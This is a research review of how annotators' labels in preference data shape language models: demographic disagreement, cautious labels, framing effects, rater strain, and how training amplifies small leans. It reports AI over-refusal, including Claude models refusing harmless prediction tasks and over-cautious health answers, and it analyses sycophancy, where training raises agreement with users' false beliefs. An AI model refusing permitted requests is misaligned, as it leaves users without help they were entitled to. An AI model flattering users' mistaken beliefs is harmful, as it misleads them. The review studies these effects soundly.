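In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) compared how much members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else. White men stood out most, and theirs was the only such result in DICES that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole pool. But the data included only nine White men, so a few unusually tolerant people could have produced the pattern.

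Demographics predict individual safety ratings poorly. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model with separate components that could specialise in the judgments of different demographic groups. It did well on a large toxicity dataset, where age and other traits predicted ratings, but a fine-tuned Llama model without those components did better on DICES.

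The larger set seems designed to compare the US and India, but that comparison is mostly missing from this work. Aroyo and colleagues reported results only for the US set. Homan and colleagues pooled both sets, but their statistical models include ethnicity, not country. The South Asian annotators are the closest substitute for annotators in India, but some of them may live in the US. The case for a difference between the two countries is therefore weaker than the dataset's design suggests.

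Annotators sometimes label a conversation unsafe because they misunderstood the task or the instructions were unclear, not because they have a low tolerance for risk. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each DICES annotator's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely, although the task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

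The researchers also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, while those with no more than a high school education labelled it safe. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, more educated people gave lower harm ratings. The effect of education on caution seems to depend on the kind of harm. A college graduate may be relaxed about a question on private gun sales but strict about anything that resembles medical advice.

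### Cautious labels and over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines requests that are harmless, or whose benefits outweigh their risks. Preference data can cause this even if no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators have thresholds below 2 percent and choose the refusal in the painkiller example. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of refusing. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards refusing everyone who asks this question, including the 98 percent whom the answer would have helped safely.

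Annotators may also underestimate what a refusal costs. The threshold formula above sets its value at zero, but a user who gets no answer may stay in pain or find worse advice elsewhere. If the refusal costs her c, the annotator should prefer the answer whenever

p < (b + c) / (b + L)

If being refused is twice as bad for the user as relief is good, the threshold for the annotator who puts the damage at 100 times the benefit rises from 1.0 to 3.0 percent, so even this cautious annotator should now prefer the answer. Annotators could easily leave out c, the harm of being refused, because they can see the dangerous sentence on the screen but never learn what happened to the user who was turned away.

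*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious answers to health questions are unethical and dangerous for patients. The paper rejects adjusting the level of caution to each user, because that would mean giving AI companies details of people's mental health, criminal records and finances. It recommends instead that models take account of context and avoid excessive caution with everybody.

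Li and colleagues found some direct evidence of over-refusal while testing something else. They asked language models to predict how harmful annotators would find each prompt, which does not require producing harmful content. Claude Opus 4 refused 15 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11 percent, while none of the other models tested refused. Both Claude models date from 2025, and their refusals could have come from preference data, written rules or a separate filter. The mechanism makes it likely that annotators' labels contribute to over-refusal, but neither this study nor *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* measures how much.

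The way a developer combines labels can add to the caution. Oesterling and colleagues suggest starting with rules that fit the majority's labels and adding rules that fit those of under-represented groups, so that a filter catches whatever any of these groups considers harmful. This would protect people whose concerns a majority vote ignores. But a rule in their system can only count towards "unsafe", so adding a group can never make the filter more permissive, even if that group values an answer the filter blocks.

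Replacing annotators with AI graders would not remove the need to choose a threshold. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same answers about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. AI graders may also represent human disagreement badly. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the spread of people's answers to survey questions and experiments. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided, as they usually are on borderline safety questions. Developers can instead write down when a refusal is right, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards, but they still have to pick a threshold.

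### Choices between gambles

Training a model to avoid dangerous answers might also make it avoid risk in general. Economists have tested this by giving models gambles and investment decisions, and their results conflict.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) provides the best evidence that training increases risk aversion. The study asked 30 language models how much of $10 they would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling or losing the investment. It gains nothing on average, so a risk-averse investor would keep the money. Overall, the models tended to be risk-averse, but some were risk-neutral and some were risk-seeking.

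They then fine-tuned a base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on data meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. Before this training, the model mostly described itself as neutral towards risk. Afterwards, it described itself as risk-averse in 98 percent of its responses. It also invested less and moved money from a stock fund to government bonds. Telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

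The training also affected a more practical task, in which the model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for a version trained only on harmlessness, and 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities, which no longer made useful forecasts.

The effect is large, but it was found in one small model, which the researchers fine-tuned on ethical examples instead of using RLHF. The experiment shows that training for good behaviour can make a model more averse to financial risk as a side effect. It doesn't show that ordinary preference annotations usually make models more risk-averse.

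*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found the opposite tendency. The two language models it tested, Llama and OLMo, were strongly risk-seeking compared with standard models of human behaviour. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models an investment task and found all of them risk-averse, to different degrees. The models' preferences also changed with the prompt in ways that a consistent investor's would not, so some of the conflict between studies may come from differences in their prompts.

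None of the three compares a model before and after training on ordinary human preference annotations, which would settle the question. A model's choices between gambles are also weak evidence of what it will refuse to do. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* describes a study in which models answered a standard questionnaire on risk-taking. Their risk tolerance varied from one area of life to another, so a model that takes large risks when investing may still refuse to discuss painkillers.

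However, developers can change a model's attitude to risk on purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to a chosen level of risk aversion, so at least for investments, a developer who knows what level suits a product doesn't have to accept whatever training happened to produce.

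## Task framing: how the question and the working conditions shape the answer

Suppose an annotator with settled views on risk judges the two painkiller answers on three different forms. The first asks which answer is better, the second asks how harmful each answer is from 0 to 100, and the third asks whether giving a dose breaks a rule against medical advice. Her verdict may differ between forms even though the answers are the same. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the question is asked rather than by what the annotator is judging.

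Researchers have measured framing effects in most parts of an annotation task, though more often with tweets, images and survey questions than with chatbot answers. Pay, fatigue and time pressure may have similar effects, but there is much less evidence for this.

### Wording and order

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording affect people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. The choice of verb changes the results, even though not forbidding the advertisements is logically the same as allowing them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, and preference annotation consists largely of opinions.

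Ghafouri and colleagues tried something similar with requests to a chatbot. Fifteen people rated how harmful it would be to answer each prompt in two pairs. The prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. The average ratings of the two versions differed by 17.7 points out of 100, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. The paper also reports that about 13 percent of participants, which would be two people, ever changed their rating by 15 points or more between versions. That is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

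The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3 percent of tweets and offensive language in 40.0 percent. In another arrangement with a different question order, the shares were 39.3 and 33.8 percent.

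The order of the items also affects their scores. In an experiment from *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for good and bad items were close together at the start of the sequence and further apart at the end. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, while the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers may hold back extreme scores until they know what range to expect.

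An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. Each annotator on that project saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects should mostly average out across annotators, which they wouldn't if everyone saw them in the same order.

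### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

A developer can ask annotators to score each answer separately or to choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared these formats on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Some annotators rated each answer alone, from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a win, and found that the two formats disagreed on about 59 percent of pairs.

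| Result for the same pair | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| One format gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involved ties. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14 percent of all pairs, although that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

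Some of it was also ordinary disagreement between people, because 13 annotators did the ratings and a different 13 did the rankings. The paper separately finds that one annotator's rankings match the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point when only one side gives a tie. By the same scoring rule, the ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time. The comparison is inexact because two pooled judgments should agree more often than a pooled judgment and a single person's. Still, the change of format probably explains much less than the 59 percent figure suggests.

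The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its ratings and rankings disagreed on 58 percent of them, again mostly because of ties. A change of annotator can't explain this disagreement, since the same model made both sets of judgments.

The difference may arise partly because people weigh different qualities when they see two answers together. In one example, annotators who ranked the pair preferred a dense answer and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the first one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring density, so it isn't clear how the format usually affects judgements of density.

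Whether people compare answers directly or score them separately can also change how much better a trained model appears. One study used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, then measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on rankings raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

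When the form allowed ties, annotators called 31 percent of pairs equal. On a form without that option, such as Anthropic's eight-point scale, the result depends on how annotators break ties. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators see no difference between two answers and the other 70 split evenly. If the 30 flip coins, the expected vote is 50 to 50 and the reward model learns to score the answers equally. If they all pick the longer answer, it wins 65 to 35, and the reward model learns a score gap of ln(65/35), or about 0.62, that comes entirely from annotators who had no preference.

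A tie option lets annotators record that they found two answers equally good, but the standard Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Bansal and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training on rankings, which discarded that information.

### Harm to you and harm to others

A question about harm often leaves open who might suffer it. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) made this explicit when building DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. The study recruited 637 annotators from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and used 1,000 images paired with the provocative prompts that had produced them. Each annotator saw about 50 of these pairs and answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale, with "Unsure" as a further option.

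On average, people thought the images would seem more harmful to others than they did to themselves. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, a companion study, give the average scores by group, from 0 for not harmful to 4 for completely harmful:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
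| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The same people answered both questions, so differences between annotators can't explain the shift. The choice of question also changes how much groups seem to disagree. Women's average exceeds men's by 0.21 on the personal question but only 0.08 on the question about others. The gap between Black and White annotators falls from 0.39 to 0.19, so a developer who asked only about others would see about half as much disagreement between these two groups.

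This is probably because the personal question asks for the annotator's own reaction, while the other asks for a prediction of other people's. Someone who isn't troubled by a violent image may still know that many people would be, and annotators who react differently can share that knowledge. If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", each annotator has to decide which question to answer, and the label doesn't record which one they chose.

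Wang and colleagues also read the 5,372 comments that annotators left and found that harm scores included judgments the form had no separate place for. The instructions told annotators to concentrate on the image, but some also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated technical flaws as harm. One annotator took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another noted the distortion in a different image and called it harmless.

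### Asking for facts and asking about rules

Developers sometimes split a safety rule into factual questions, as DICES did with its 16 questions about each conversation. This looks more objective than asking annotators directly whether the rule was broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two approaches give the same result.

The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge every item under each condition. In the factual condition, annotators did not see the rule and reported whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the rule condition,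 annotators read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Of the meals annotators disagreed on most, 63 percent received significantly different labels under the two conditions.

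Counting any "yes" as a violation lets stray errors accumulate, but this can't fully explain the result, because annotators also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging a violation. Missing context didn't account for the result either, since a gap remained when the researchers told people in the factual condition that, for instance, the clothes were for an office or school.

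Some other changes to the task made no significant difference, including whether the question asked about violating the rule or complying with it, and whether annotators gave their verdict before or after checking the facts. Framing effects therefore need testing case by case.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could hurt someone. An annotator may readily call a skirt short but want to be surer before saying that its wearer broke the dress code. If so, part of what looks like a person's own risk threshold depends on the question.

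Models trained on the factual labels predicted violations too often. Their accuracy in predicting people's verdicts fell about as much as if the researchers had deliberately corrupted 20 to 40 percent of the labels. By analogy, annotators would probably flag more chatbot answers if asked whether an answer contains medical advice than if asked whether it breaks a rule against medical advice, although this experiment didn't include chatbot answers.

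### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Research on surveys and decision-making suggests that people often have no definite preference before they are asked. This makes these effects harder to correct than if a poor question merely distorted an existing preference.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. Later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They also found that adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

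The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People may care about a subject but have no preference until someone asks, and then form one from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. One sign of such a constructed preference is a preference reversal, in which people choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher when they score the two separately.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing showed that people's tolerance for risk depends on whether a gamble appears as a gain or a loss. In a standard example, people choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a 10 percent mortality rate instead of a 90 percent survival rate. An annotator might likewise accept the painkiller answer after reading that the drug is safe for 98 percent of people, and reject it after reading that the drug harms 2 percent.

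Non-attitudes and constructed preferences have different consequences for training, because only a constructed preference contains any information about what the annotator values. If an annotator picks answer A in 75 percent of the settings in which a developer might ask, she has a weak preference for A, and it may be reasonable to train on it. But a developer usually asks in only one setting. If that setting pushes most annotators the same way, its effect looks like a shared value in the dataset.

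### Testing annotators for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to sort preference annotations into four categories. Each example below, from PRISM, shows one annotator's scores for the same answer on different occasions.

| Category | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but answered anyway | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
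| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a preference on the spot | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the score with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for instance because the annotator didn't read the answer | An answer that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
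| Genuine preference | The annotator held a real view, perhaps not yet a settled one | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

Four proposed tests can help distinguish non-attitudes, where annotators have no position, from constructed preferences, which are still forming, and from shortcuts. A developer can have annotators judge the same item again later, and changed judgments suggest non-attitudes. If judgments change when the same content is worded differently, that suggests constructed preferences. If they change when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, that suggests annotators are taking shortcuts. Incoherent judgments across several items that involve the same value could mean either that a person has no position or that it is still forming.

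The researchers could try only part of this with existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions don't show how common each problem is overall, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which almost follows from their definition of the term.

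Even the greeting has other possible explanations. The annotator may have seen it beside answers of different quality each time. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean annotators sometimes left the slider near the middle.

The amount of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. The main analysis found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683, or 20 percent, but a robustness check on nearly 44,000 pairs found a rate of 55 percent. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which an annotator would have good reason to score differently.

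People can be fairly consistent even on matters of taste. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, used subjective labels such as "annoying" and gave two annotators 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator kept the original label on 61 of the repeats, and the other on 67.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, the dataset of borderline requests that 100 people rated for harm, to test the effect of wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent. In 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons on these three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

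Most of these individual swings cancelled out. For two of the three equivalent pairs, the average ratings of the two versions differed by about one point or less. For the reactor pair, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. This drop shows a systematic bias from wording, while the swings in the other two pairs look like noise.

Even the noise may have little to do with wording. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much their ratings would have varied without rewording. One researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, one pair matches a general question about how security researchers find weaknesses in software with a request for detailed steps. A careful annotator could reasonably rate the second as more harmful.

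### Removing inconsistent annotators

Inconsistency matters most if it remains after developers pool the ratings. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a group. They divided that variation by the amount they would expect from grouping the same annotator's ratings at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

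The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. In the paper's simulated majority votes by groups of five, filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The counts in the appendix are hard to reconcile with this. Seventeen labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11 percent, and the two counts together almost 19 percent. The headline figure may combine both filters, or the simulation may have used fewer prompts.

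A bigger problem is that the ratio can penalise good judgment. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and extreme requests about the same subject. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about buying a gun legally and 95 to a request for a smuggling guide is making a sensible distinction, but doing so raises her ratio. Someone who gives every prompt about guns a 90 looks more consistent. Filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning annotators and leave a dataset that favours caution.

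Inconsistent annotators are also hard to spot in advance. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, so better screening for inattention would probably not remove all of it. They also argue that a more elaborate statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because it would treat an absent preference and one that depends on wording as different amounts of the same error, although the two need different remedies. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, but this part of their argument relies on the questionable ratio.

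Another objection is cost, to which the paper replies that even a small set of repeated items is informative. The paper also predicts that human preferences will remain central to safety training even as developers rely more on rewards that a computer can check. It concedes that nobody has shown how common these problems are across real training datasets, or whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

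### Pay, fatigue and time pressure

Working conditions can also change what annotators notice and how long they spend weighing it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, presents 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers that the union conducted with TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour, compared with the $50 or more that one Project Lily contractor reported. More than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87 percent regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

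These are workers' own reports, from a union campaigning for better conditions, and they cover many kinds of data work. They show that many workers feel rushed and unprepared, but the survey didn't measure whether this changes their labels.

Time pressure plausibly biases annotators' judgments. Survey respondents are known to take mental shortcuts to make a long questionnaire less tiring. If many hurried annotators treated length or a confident tone as a sign of quality, their judgments would be systematically biased toward long or confident answers. None of the studies here tests this by varying how much time annotators have to compare chatbot answers.

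The writing-style study showed no sign that fatigue builds up within a batch, though with only two annotators this is very weak evidence. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the work. The other's was steady within each of two batches, labelled on different days, but on recent papers it rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second.

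Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could have a more specific effect. Annotators under sustained strain, for instance from reading many conversations about abuse or self-harm, might come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user immediately and postpone advice. They call such a change in an annotator's condition a rater state shift.

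Let p₀ be the usual probability of choosing the more comforting answer, f the share of judgments that annotators make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The dataset as a whole then shows

p = p₀ + fδ

If unstrained annotators prefer the comforting answer with probability p₀ = 0.5, strain raises that probability by 0.15, and a fifth of judgments come from strained annotators, then the overall probability p is 0.53. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, in favour of the comforting answer.

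Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and judgments within a team have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of annotators by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of 0.03, but a developer who treated the judgments as independent would be far too confident in the result.

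All these values are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from annotators. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. There is much less direct evidence of strain among people who compare chatbot answers, and none yet that strain changes which answers they prefer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. It would use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how soon and how often a model validates the user before offering advice. They predict strong validation on the distressing prompts and ordinary behaviour on the neutral ones. But a company could train a model to behave that way on purpose, so finding the pattern wouldn't show that strained annotators caused it.

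A direct test would track individual annotators to see whether their preferences drift as they read more distressing material, controlling for changes in topics, guidelines and models. If their choices stayed stable, the hypothesis would lose much of its support. Outside researchers can't run this test on commercial preference data because it requires companies' private records of who judged what and when.

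## How a lean in the labels becomes a model's behaviour

Suppose hurried annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time. Few developers would notice a lean of five points, but it can make a model write the longer answer almost nine times in ten.

### From 55 percent to 88 percent

When the labels favour the longer answer 55–45, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. During reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The smaller β is, the further the model can drift to raise its score.

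Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible solution to this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by exp(0.20/β), which is about 7.4 when β = 0.1. If the starting model wrote long and short answers equally often, the odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, and about 88 percent of answers are long.

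Put another way, training raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. Starting from an even split, this gives the following shares of long answers:

| Annotators who choose the long answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split, and at lower values of β it exaggerates that split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no penalty, a 51–49 split would lead the model to give only the majority's answer.

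The 53 percent row matches the earlier example based on Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained annotators. With β = 0.1, a three-point shift in the votes becomes a 27-point shift in the model's answers.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that any other differences between answers are spread equally among long and short ones. Real training usually falls short of that solution, and developers often stop it early, so training moves toward 88 percent but may not reach it. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but switching to it doesn't help because it aims at the same solution.

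### What the starting model adds

The result depends heavily on the even split at the start. If the starting model already wrote long answers 90 percent of the time, the same labels and the same β would raise that to 98.5 percent. If it wrote them 10 percent of the time, it would reach only 45 percent and still write mostly short answers. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's lean carries over into the trained model even when β is 1 and the reward model represents annotators perfectly.

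Rare kinds of answer can almost disappear. Sampling results in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that models write answers with traditional values perhaps 4 percent of the time. If annotators prefer the alternative by 55 to 45, the formula with β = 0.1 reduces that share to 0.6 percent. An annotator in a later round would then hardly ever see a traditional answer to choose.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. When they compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave one answer an almost infinitely higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since every extra word multiplies in another probability. That weakens the evidence somewhat, because two particular texts can have very different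 probabilities even if the model writes both kinds of answer fairly often.

They propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29 to 41 percent. Some of the amplification therefore comes from the training objective, which a developer can change without altering the labels.

### When training favours agreement

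Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong, is a more harmful lean than length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. With light training, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. The increase is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.20 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 0.1 percent to only 0.7 percent.

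With heavier training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average score. For example, a model might have ten equally common answers that agree with the user. Annotators choose each of nine over a correction 55 percent of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 5 percent of the time. The score gap is +0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, which gives an average of −0.11. Very light training, with β = 10, lowers the share of agreeing answers slightly, from 50 to 49.8 percent. With heavier training, at β = 0.1, the tenth answer almost disappears, the other nine become more common, and the share rises to 87 percent, although a developer who checked only the average score would expect it to fall.

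To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest.

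They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a shortcut called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the score gap predicts the direction of change, and the test is fairly demanding because the researchers measured the gap on answers from a different model. The test doesn't show that annotators caused the gap, since nobody altered the labels.

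### Pooling annotators who disagree

Annotators may share a lean, but they also want different things, and a single reward model has to merge their choices into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which annotator made the choice. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that gives an answer credit for the share of votes it wins against each alternative.

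Suppose 51 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. Each answer's points are the sum of its vote shares in the two comparisons it takes part in:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.49 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives scores of 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, although most annotators put A first and A beats both B and C in direct votes. The reward model therefore predicts that 67 percent of annotators would choose B over A, when only 49 percent do. If a starting model wrote all three equally often, training it with β = 0.1 would make it write B more than 99.9 percent of the time.

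B is a defensible winner, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 49 percent rank A last. But C's effect on the result should worry a developer. Nobody prefers C to B, yet A would have scored higher than B if C had been left out. The responses a developer happens to include can therefore decide which of the others wins. Impossibility theorems show that no voting rule is free of such oddities.

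The Borda count also rewards lying. If A's supporters pretended to like C better than B, B would fall to 0.98 points, C would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.02. Paid contractors would struggle to coordinate this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might manage it.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can learn any set of scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Real datasets contain comparisons only between responses the model happened to write, so pairs are weighted unevenly, which may change the winner.

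Votes also don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant is a small nuisance to 80 percent of users, a loss of 1 each, and a gain of 10 for each of the other 20 percent. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 1.2 per user. But the vote is 80 to 20 against, and with β = 0.1, training divides the odds of mentioning the grant by about a million.

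The paper acknowledges that ignoring intensity isn't always a mistake, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. If the hidden disagreement is spread the same way for every answer, the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by average benefit. The grant fails this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

Pooling labels that answer different questions does similar damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic HH data in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and half record which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

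| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model has no information about which question an annotator was answering, so on jailbreaks it ends up between the two. Some methods keep such groups apart, but ordinary reward modelling does not use them.

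### What annotators contribute and what the reward model adds

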